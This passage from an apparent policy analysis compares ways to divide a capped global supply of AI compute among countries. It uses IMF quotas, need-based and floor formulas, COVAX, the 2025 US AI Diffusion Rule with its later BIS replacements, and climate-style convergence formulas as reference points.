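China's actual quota is less than half of what the formula would give it. The formula only guides negotiations, and any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.5%, enough to block a change by itself. If votes followed the formula, it would have 13.99% and lose that veto. On average, members have grandfathered about 70% of past quota increases, distributing them in proportion to existing quotas.

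Applying the formula strictly would also reduce the shares of sub-Saharan Africa and of the poorest quarter of members as a group. Their economies have grown too little to keep their current shares under the formula.

Colodenco and colleagues cite research showing that the drafters of the original 1944 formula chose its variables and weights to fit shares that the major powers had already agreed on. They constrain their own proposals in a similar way, considering only formulas that preserve the American and European vetoes and don't give China one. One of these formulas raises the weight of GDP to 85% and drops openness and reserves.

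The latest completed review left every member's share unchanged. In December 2023, the governors approved a 50% increase in quotas, to about $960 billion, distributed in proportion to members' existing quotas. According to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023), members still disagreed about the formula and how far to adjust the shares. The governors asked for possible approaches to adjusting them, including a new formula, by June 2025.

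The IMF still had no new formula in April 2026, when it published general principles, including one against "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review (IMF, 2026). The 2023 quota increase still lacked consent from enough members, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress in October. That month, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for a new formula with a clear timetable.

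A compute treaty could avoid this by adjusting shares automatically when new GDP figures came out, unless members voted to stop the change. Governments would then have to accept future losses of share when they signed. They would also have more reason than IMF members to exaggerate their output. A larger IMF quota requires a country to pay in more money, while a larger share of the cap would be free unless the treaty charged for it.

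## What if shares follow need?

Dividing permits by economic output at market exchange rates would give sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the fewest doctors per person, less than 2% of them. Dividing them by need could give the region far more, but its share would depend heavily on how governments define need.

### Four meanings of need

The simplest meaning of need is a minimum for basic services. Everyone's local clinic, school and public office should have enough inference compute to use AI. Each person has the same claim, so countries receive permits in proportion to their population.

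Need can also mean low income. Poor people can't pay world prices for AI services, and an extra hour of computing may do more for someone who has little else.

Economists might prefer to measure need by unmet demand, meaning the AI services people would pay for but can't get. A tight cap would create unmet demand almost everywhere, but most of it would come from rich countries, where companies have the most money to spend.

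Finally, a country may depend on AI because it has too few experts. According to World Health Organization (WHO) data, India has roughly 7 doctors per 10,000 people and sub-Saharan Africa has 2 or 3, compared with more than 20 in China and about 36 in the United States.

The table compares permits for four places using a rough measure of each meaning of need, with India's permits set at 100. It uses GDP as a proxy for demand and assumes a target of 20 doctors per 10,000 people.

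| Meaning of need | Measure | India | Sub-Saharan Africa | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic services | Population | 100 | 87 | 97 | 24 |
| Low income | Population divided by income per head (PPP) | 100 | 195 | 40 | 3 |
| Unmet demand | GDP at market rates | 100 | 51 | 474 | 746 |
| Lack of experts | Doctors needed to reach 20 per 10,000 people | 100 | 117 | 0 | 0 |

India and sub-Saharan Africa would get similar shares if governments measured need by population or by shortage of doctors, but sub-Saharan Africa would get about twice as much as India if they measured it by income. China would get almost as much as India by population but nothing by shortage of doctors. Cuba is poor but has more doctors per person than almost any other country, so it would gain from a measure based on income and lose from one based on doctors. Measuring the shortage of teachers or engineers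 instead would change the order again.

### Why present use is a poor guide

Companies already publish figures on who uses AI, so governments might be tempted to use them to measure need. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies, using anonymised records of activity on Microsoft products and adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. The table's first-quarter figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for South Africa, from IT-Online. Its second-quarter figures come from two news reports, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and one from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

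| Country or region | People aged 15–64 using generative AI, first quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Africa | 23.1% | – |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

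The UAE's second-quarter figure comes from InfoQuest. IT之家 gives 70.1%, the same as the first-quarter figure, and may have repeated it. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the Microsoft estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Anthropic's records cover only its own model, Claude, but they include each country's share of use. The United States had 21.6% of Claude use in Anthropic's 2025 data. India came second, with 5.8% in Anthropic's November 2025 sample. That is nearly six times India's assumed share of the world's compute but only a third of its share of the world's population. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the data don't measure demand there.

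The regional rates imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, because so many more people live there. Dividing permits by number of users would therefore favour poor countries much more than dividing them by present holdings. But it would count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Dividing by tokens or spending instead would move most of the permits back to rich countries.

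Any measure of use also misses people who can't get online. Microsoft puts internet access at 90% in the Global North and 66% in the Global South. Dividing the first-quarter rates by internet access gives about 31% and 23%, which shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 7. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text. South Koreans' needs hardly changed in the second half of 2025, but their use of AI rose by about five percentage points after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean.

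Price keeps other people from using AI. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), calculates that this was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. If permits followed the first-quarter figures, the UAE would get almost four times the world average per working-age person. Some of the least developed countries, where fewer than 10% of people use AI, would get at most slightly more than half the average.

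### A floor for everyone and more for the poor

A formula can combine a minimum for everyone with extra permits for poor countries. Let f be the number of permits each country receives per resident, P the world's population and y_i income per head in country i. The permits left after paying for the floor go to countries by population, weighted inversely to income:

permits for country i = f × P_i + (C − f × P) × w_i

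w_i = (P_i / y_i) / (P_1 / y_1 + P_2 / y_2 + … + P_n / y_n)

If two countries have equal populations, the one with half the income per head gets twice as many of the remaining permits. At f = 0, there is no floor. At f = C / P, the floor uses up the whole cap, so all permits are allocated equally per person.

With a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents, the world average is about an hour of H100 time per person per week. The table uses floors of 15 and 45 minutes a week, or about 1.5 and 4.6 permits per 1,000 people. The lower floor takes up a quarter of the cap and the higher one three-quarters. Income is measured at purchasing power parity.

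| Country or region | Compute today | Equal per-capita share | Floor of 15 minutes | Floor of 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| China | 10 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| European Union | 4 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| India | 1 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 18.9 |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 22.4 |
| Rest of the world | 11.9 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 35.4 |

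A higher floor is worse for the poorest countries, because Americans and Europeans receive it too and less remains to divide according to income. Raising the floor from 15 to 45 minutes would cut the average share in sub-Saharan Africa from about 2.4 hours a week to about 89 minutes, and raise the average American's from about 23 minutes to about 49. The entry for the rest of the world is too low, because averaging Japan's income with Bangladesh's hides how poor Bangladesh is.

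Suppose people use the floor for Bornstein and Bedi's 750-token queries, and the chips run at a tenth of their full speed. Fifteen minutes of H100 time a week would then cover about 110 queries per person, and 45 minutes about 330. OpenAI's 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025 averaged only two a week per person worldwide. Agents would use up the floor much faster. A million-token task would take three hours of H100 time, or 12 weeks of the 15-minute floor.

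A minimum for basic services might need much less. If health, school and government services used 20 short queries per person each week, the whole world would need about 4% of the cap. Sub-Saharan Africa would need 0.7 units, seven times what it has now but a small fraction of what the income-weighted formula would give it. These estimates assume that AI only answers questions. The minimum would be much larger if AI agents took over much of the work of teachers and doctors.

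### Necessities and luxuries

The philosopher Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) is the best-known argument for protecting a minimum. Shue borrowed Agarwal and Narain's contrast between a poor farmer's rice field and a rich family's car, and objected to climate treaties that would treat emissions from the two as interchangeable. Emissions might be cheapest to cut in the rice field, but the farmer would lose food, while the driver would lose only a convenience. Shue thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries, and he wanted to guarantee the poor a minimum quantity of emissions.

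Applied to compute, Shue's principle would protect a nurse's diagnostic tool before a system that ranks advertisements. But inspectors would struggle to tell the two uses apart. Rich countries have hospitals as well as advertisers, so a national share based on income would separate necessities from luxuries only roughly.

AI is also less obviously a necessity than food, because a clinic that loses access to a model can usually go back to its old methods. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how an International Rescue Committee team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. This took very little computing and may save lives, but the women still needed midwives and a way to reach them. A country would have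 a stronger claim to a protected minimum where AI replaces experts who take years to train.

The Greenhouse Development Rights framework turned a similar idea into numbers. Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict designed it to divide the cost of cutting emissions, and their 2008 edition set a development threshold of $7,500 a year per person at PPP. People below the threshold owe nothing. A country's capacity is the income its people have above the threshold, and its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. The country's share of the burden is the average of the two:

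share of burden = ½ × share of world capacity + ½ × share of world responsibility

For 2010 this gave the United States about 33% of the burden, the European Union 26%, China 5.5% and India 0.5%. The threshold applies to individuals, so a rich Indian adds to India's burden, while a poor American adds nothing to the American one. The floor formula above uses national averages, so it would treat every Indian as equally poor.

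The framework divides a cut, so it suits a cap set below the current total. Suppose governments wanted to cut 10 of the world's 100 units of compute, and used the framework with present compute in place of past emissions but with the 2010 figures for capacity. The United States would give up about 5.1 units, or 7% of its compute. The EU would give up 1.6 units, or about 40%, because it is rich but has few data centres. The 2010 EU figures include Britain, so the EU's actual loss would be somewhat smaller. The climate framework lets rich countries meet their obligations by paying for cuts abroad. A compute version would need the same option, which might mean European governments paying American companies to switch off chips.

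### What happened when vaccines followed population, then need

COVAX, an international scheme to buy and distribute Covid-19 vaccines, planned to divide doses in much the same way as the floor formula. Under the plan the WHO published in September 2020, every participating country would first receive doses in proportion to its population, until it had enough for 20% of its people. After that, countries facing a greater threat from the virus, or with weaker health systems, would receive doses faster. The plan also set aside a reserve of up to 5% for humanitarian use.

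COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. Rich countries had already signed their own contracts with manufacturers, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted exports that spring. Because COVAX allocated doses by population, it also sent vaccine to countries that hardly needed it. The Associated Press reported that by late June 2021 COVAX had sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than double what it sent to all of Africa that month.

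By the time supplies were plentiful, many governments couldn't use them quickly. In January 2022 COVAX had 436 million doses to allocate, but lower-income countries asked for only 100 million for delivery by the end of May, according to Reuters. Some lacked refrigerators and staff, and some had received earlier doses close to their expiry dates. COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed at the end of 2023. By then, 57% of people in the lower-income countries it supported had received a full first course, compared with 67% worldwide.

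COVAX probably saved many lives, but its allocation rule applied only to the doses it could obtain. A compute treaty would face the same problem if it gave Ethiopia permits while the United States controlled exports of the chips needed to use them. But a binding cap would give the treaty one advantage over COVAX by also limiting how much inference rich countries could run outside the scheme.

### Measuring need when permits depend on it

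Under the floor formula, a government gains by making its economy look smaller, whereas under GDP-weighted allocation it gains by making its economy look larger. A country that understated its income by 10% would get about 11% more of the permits above the floor. Nigeria's 40.8% upward revision of its GDP would have cut its claim on those permits by 29%. Honest statisticians can also disagree by large amounts. Using market exchange rates instead of PPP would raise India's total under the 15-minute floor from 21.0 to 27.7 units, a difference of more than 3 million permits.

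Letting governments classify themselves would be worse. At the World Trade Organization, members decide for themselves whether they count as developing countries, and others have disputed some of those claims for years. The United Nations has a stricter list of least developed countries, based on income, health and education, and economic vulnerability, but it leaves out most of the world's poor people because India isn't on it.

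Basing shares on missing services can penalize progress. If permits followed the shortage of doctors, a government that trained more of them would lose compute. The income formula has a milder version of this problem. If India's income per head kept growing about 3.4% a year faster than the world's, its claim on the permits above the floor would fall by more than a quarter in ten years, even though its companies would probably want more compute by then.

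Incumbents would lose even more than under equal per-capita allocation. The United States would have permits for only about 2% of its present chips under the 15-minute floor and 5% under the 45-minute floor. China would do better than expected for its income, since even the smaller floor would give it slightly more permits than it has chips. If neither permits nor chips could move between countries, only 27 of the world's 100 units could run on the first day under the smaller floor, and 31 under the larger.

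Poor countries would also have to pay to use their permits, and sub-Saharan Africa lacks the power and data centres to use even a per-capita share at home. In a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies, T20 Brasil warns that public money spent on AI compute in the Global South leaves less for health and education. A government that built data centres to use its permits might end up with fewer of the services that justified its larger share.

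### Shared facilities and guaranteed access

Governments could meet many of these needs without giving poor countries large national shares. Dennis and colleagues describe three things that could be shared instead: inputs to AI, such as compute; access to finished models; and the money AI earns. They suggest that states could buy compute together, much as European states jointly fund particle physics at CERN, and choose users by agreed criteria, such as where they live and whether their work would benefit poorer countries. Subsidies or lower prices could provide access to models. Money is the most flexible of the three, since a health ministry could spend it on nurses if it needed them more than AI.

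At a United Nations internet forum in June 2025, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed a "Gavi for AI", after the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), he described three working groups: one to manage the money, one to decide what to buy and one to share it out. Steibel put Brazil's share of world computing power at 0.2%, but he wanted to widen access and didn't think every country needed its own capacity. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI objected that unequal access was only part of the problem because "everyone needs more". Under a fixed cap, the capacity for a shared pool would have to come from other users.

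A pool based on need might not have to be large. At 20 short queries per person per week, a pool for the whole of sub-Saharan Africa would need about 340,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than xAI has at its two Memphis sites. The chips would cost about $10 billion. The pool could be smaller still if governments adapt cheap, specialised "small AI" to local languages and tasks, as the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises. Many small models are free to download, but Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, point out that people without the computers and skills to run free models still can't use them. They recommend a public-interest compute strategy that covers inference as well as development.

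Dennis and colleagues say such schemes might be redundant, because prices are falling and many people can already use good models for free. That argument is weaker under a binding cap, since scarcity would push prices up and companies might drop free users first. Dennis and colleagues also worry that wider access could help people misuse AI. The operators of a pool that offers models over the internet can monitor and limit what users do, which is harder once a government has its own chips.

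The same control makes recipients dependent on the countries that host a pool, which could cut off access during a dispute or offer it only in return for political support. The record on aid gives recipients little reason to rely on promises alone. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. T20 Brasil opposes hardware that lets one government remotely disable another's computers unless the countries have agreed to it. A pool's charter would need similar protections, such as sites in several countries and a rule that no single host can suspend a member.

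Governments would still have to divide the pool. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether shares should be equal for every state, follow population or favour the least developed countries. But less would be at stake than in dividing the whole cap, and a pool could move unused hours from one country to another within the same day.

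## What happened when the United States set chip limits country by country?

In January 2025 the United States published national ceilings on AI chips for about 150 countries. No government has come closer to dividing compute country by country. The United States imposed the ceilings alone, as the main supplier, and sorted countries by how much it trusted them, not by their capacity, population, output or need.

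The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so it could limit what a factory in Taiwan sent to India. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

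### Three groups of countries

The top group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally bring in as many chips as they liked if they certified that they met certain conditions. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. Everyone else was in the middle group, and each country there got the same ceiling. As a formula:

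ceiling for country i = t_i × 49,901 H100-equivalents

Here t_i stands for trust. It was effectively 0 for the bottom group and 1 for the middle group, and it rose to as much as 2 if a government gave the United States security assurances. The top group had no limit on chips.

Only Washington could say what a country's t_i was, whereas anyone can look up its population or GDP. BIS gave two tests for the top group: whether a government had taken steps to stop chips leaking to rivals, and whether its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) infers a third, unofficial test: whether a country's own export controls closely matched America's. Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal missed the top group despite belonging to NATO, and Singapore,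 which buys American F-35 fighters, was in the same group as Yemen.

BIS set the limits in Total Processing Performance (TPP). The H100 figures below are TPP amounts divided by 15,831, the TPP of one H100 according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
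| Country ceiling, 2025–27 in total | 790 million | 49,901 |
| Country ceiling with security assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,802 |
| Approved company, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

Small orders and the chips of approved companies did not count towards the country ceiling. Companies seeking approval had to meet strict rules on security and ties to China, and satisfy four American government departments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Emirati firm G42 as an example of a possible applicant.

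Identical ceilings work like the equal share per state. India would have had one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people, and Estonia one for every 27 people. Identical ceilings make some sense for limiting training, because one large cluster is about as dangerous in Estonia as in India. BIS did have training in mind, and it set the limits for approved companies about a year behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. The same ceilings make very little sense for dividing inference, because inference has to serve people.

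The ceilings were also loose for most countries and tight for a few. The ceilings for 150 countries added up to about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2024. The middle group included about forty states in sub-Saharan Africa, almost none of which could have come near its ceiling. Their combined ceiling was about 2 million, roughly 40 times what the reference table assumes the region holds now.

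### How India's ceiling would have aged

India could have come near its ceiling of 49,901 H100-equivalents very quickly. At 1.1 kilowatts each, these would draw about 55 megawatts, less than 2% of the roughly 3 gigawatts of data centres that Harithas estimated the country had planned. Patel and colleagues point out that one cloud company could use up a country's whole ceiling by building a single cluster for around $1 billion.

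The Indian government would have had no say in which companies received chips. BIS would have added up the chips it had licensed for India, with a presumption of approval until the total reached the ceiling and a policy of denial after that. A hospital network might have been denied chips because a video-streaming company had applied a month earlier and used up what remained under the ceiling.

The ceiling was to stay the same for three years while chips improved. Harithas converts it into the equivalent number of newer Nvidia chips, and the last column below shows what would have happened if BIS had capped the number of chips instead.

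| Chip | Chips allowed under India's ceiling | H100-equivalents allowed by a ceiling of 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,901 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 21,987 | 113,000 |
| GB300 | 13,192 | 189,000 |

13,192 GB300s have the same total score as 49,901 H100s, so Harithas is only partly right to treat the falling number of chips as a shrinking allowance. India would have lost ground because everyone else was adding chips. Its ceiling equalled about 0.75% of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2024 and 0.25% a year later. If the world total were 50 to 60 million at the end of 2026, the share would be 0.1% or less. To keep its 2024 share, India would have needed a ceiling of about 150,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and around 400,000 by the end of 2026.

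A ceiling on the number of chips, by contrast, would have let each country's permitted computing power grow almost fourfold as buyers moved from H100s to GB300s, without anyone deciding that it should. A country that had filled its ceiling early with older chips would have got the least computing power from it. Under either kind of ceiling, governments would need to decide in advance how it rises. BIS set such a schedule for approved companies. It raised their limit 2.7-fold during 2026, roughly as fast as the world total, but added less than 20% for 2027 and left the following years open.

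### What American companies had to keep at home

The third kind of limit was a percentage. A company based in the top group could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world if it put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

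Percentage limits don't become outdated, because they grow with the company. The five big American cloud and internet companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had won approval and put the full 7% in India, they would have had about a million there, 20 times the ceiling for India's unapproved buyers. The rule therefore did more to determine who would own computing in India than to limit the amount. It also placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so an Indian company could still send its queries to a data centre in Virginia.

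Most American companies already met the home requirement. Harithas, citing data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters in the top group. But Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have broken the 7% limit.

The rule set no limit on the total number of chips in the United States, which stood to lose only some sales. The episode is therefore not evidence of what limits an incumbent would accept for itself.

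The exemption for small orders was the weak point in the country limits. Ten Indian buyers who each used the full exemption every year for three years would have received as many chips as the ceiling allowed for all of India. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to exploit this by splitting orders among shell companies, as they say Huawei had done with other equipment. A compute treaty could also exempt small users, but counting their chips against the national share would be safer.

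### Who objected

The European Union, which had only ten of its 27 members in the top group, objected on the day of the announcement. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Goods normally move freely inside that market, but re-exporting chips from Germany to Poland would have fallen under American licensing. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, complained of unequal treatment among NATO allies.

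Estonia's ceiling per person was about a thousand times India's, and the country was unlikely to reach it soon. Its ministers still complained about being left out of the top group, in a short statement that didn't mention the size of the ceiling. Dividing a cap by GDP or population would also leave some countries with less than they want, but without implying that an ally distrusts them.

Chip makers objected to losing sales. eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* reports that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and that the Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed it. Oracle published critical blog posts. Other critics thought the rule handed the market to a few American companies. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* describes an "artificial scarcity" in the middle group of countries,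 with a small set of American companies choosing who got the chips. Patel and colleagues called the rule regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

The Gulf states' position was more mixed. Buyers there had already needed a licence for any advanced chip, so the exemption for small orders made some purchases easier. Writing a month after the rule came out, Harithas expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clearer rules but thought the Gulf governments would privately resent depending on Washington's goodwill. He also thought that middle-group countries might in time build modest AI industries using free Chinese models.

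### Withdrawal and bilateral deals

The ceilings never came into use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025). It is therefore unknown whether BIS could have kept an accurate count, how many buyers would have cheated, or where companies would have moved their data centres. The evidence covers only how governments and companies reacted to ceilings that existed on paper.

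President Trump began a tour of the Gulf the same day. That week, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. By the conversion above, that is about 132,000 H100-equivalents per company, over two and a half times the old ceiling for a country.

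The Diffusion Rule gave Kenya the same chip limit as the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the rule did not require buyers to invest in America. Once access depended on separate deals, Kenya had very little to offer compared with countries that had money to invest.

China's position changed as well. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. They include Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from a Washington think tank, explains the limit: exporters must certify that they are selling China less than half as many chips of a given model as American buyers have bought since its launch. CNAS (2026), another think tank,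 estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. China could then buy up to:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

That is 17 times the ceiling that India, a friendlier country, would have had under the rule from a year earlier. These are permitted sales, and each still needs a licence, but they show how quickly an allocation based on trust can change when one government decides which countries to trust.

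Like the naval ratios of 1922, the new limit ties one country's allowance to another's holdings. China's allowance can rise without a new decision if American companies buy more chips. But the limit applies to each chip model separately, and CNAS notes that H200 purchases had largely levelled off. China's H200 allowance would therefore level off too, while American companies bought newer chips.

### The rules in December 2026

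The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it. The rule had moved an older licence requirement, for companies based in China and other embargoed countries, into a new section, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that it did, wherever in the world such a company received the chips.

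The United States can withhold AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Virkkunen responded in almost the same words she had used about chips 17 months earlier. A country with plenty of permits and chips could still lose access to the models it wanted to run.

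Renting chips over the internet had remained a large gap. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Singapore that it could not legally buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on one suspected case, involving the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed.

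In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the gap and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents, less than half of the old exemption for small orders, and linked data centres count as one. The rule therefore depends on the user's nationality as well as the chip's location.

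The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and brought back older licence requirements for many countries. It also added new requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be diverted to China. The rule sets no numerical ceiling for these five countries, so a Malaysian company can't tell in advance how many chips it may buy. An American company building in Malaysia is exempt if it qualifies and the exporter files reports. The new requirements don't cover India or Poland, which both had ceilings in the 2025 rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence.

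## Can the rules be combined or phased in?

Governments could base each country's share on both present holdings and population, shift from the first to the second over time, or leave existing chips alone and divide only new permits. Climate researchers have studied similar options for carbon, and the ozone treaties put phased rules into law.

### Splitting the difference

The simplest combination is a weighted average of grandfathering and equal per-capita allocation:

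s_i = w × existing share + (1 − w) × population share

The weight w runs from 0, where shares depend only on population, to 1, where countries keep their current shares.

| Country or region | w = 1 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.25 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
| China | 10 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.2 |
| European Union | 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
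| India | 1 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 17.8 |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| Rest of the world | 11.9 | 18.7 | 25.6 | 32.4 | 39.2 |

Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, used this formula to divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit within a given warming limit. (Their w is the weight on population, the reverse of the w used here.) They then calculated how fast each region would have to cut its emissions for an even chance of staying below 2°C. The world would need cuts of 5.5% a year. If only population counted, Africa would need cuts of 1.4% a year and North America more than 15%. Compared with dividing by present emissions alone, an equal blend made North America's rate only about 30% higher and Africa's about 70% lower. They concluded that a blend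 was the most viable option, because it helped poor regions much more than it hurt rich ones.

Compute is much more concentrated than carbon emissions, so the same compromise takes more from the largest holder. An equal blend of present holdings and per-capita shares would leave the United States with permits for little more than half of its present chips. India would get permits for more than nine times the compute it has now, and sub-Saharan Africa 78 times. If neither permits nor chips could move between countries, about 66 of the world's 100 units of compute could run on the first day, roughly twice as many as under equal per-capita shares.

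Raupach and colleagues also tried replacing emissions with GDP and found only a moderate effect, because rich countries tend to score high on both. The effect would be larger for compute. In an equal blend, replacing existing compute with GDP at market rates would cut the American share from 38.1 to 15.2 units and raise the European Union's from 4.8 to 11.8.

### Converging by an agreed date

The weight can also change over time. In the 1990s the campaign group GCI proposed "contraction and convergence" for greenhouse gases. World emissions would contract to a safe level while national shares converged on equal shares per person. *Convergence formula*, part of the documentation for an interactive climate tool, describes the second half as a gradual transition that ends in a chosen "convergence year". If that year is T years away and the weight falls by the same amount each year, then after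 t years:

w = 1 − t / T

A cap on inference might grow instead of contracting, which would change the result a great deal. The table below assumes convergence over 20 years and constant populations. Permits are in units of today's world total.

| Year | w | US permits, frozen cap | US permits, cap grows 10% a year | Indian permits, frozen cap | Indian permits, cap grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
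| 0 | 1 | 72 | 72 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 55.1 | 88.7 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 38.1 | 98.8 | 9.4 | 24.4 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 21.2 | 88.3 | 13.6 | 56.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 | 119.7 |

Under a frozen cap, the United States would lose 3.4 units every year. If the cap grew by 10% a year, American permits would rise for about 11 years and stay above today's level until year 17. Then they would drop steeply, because the same yearly loss would be a much bigger fraction of the remaining share. In the last year, the American share would fall by 45%. If the cap doubled every year, American permits would never fall.

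A curved path would slow the change in shares near the end. If w halved every five years, for example, the United States would still have 8.4% of the cap after 20 years, but its share would fall by almost nine percentage points in the first year. If the cap grows by 10% a year, convergence on a straight path has to take at least 11 years to avoid an immediate cut in the American allowance.

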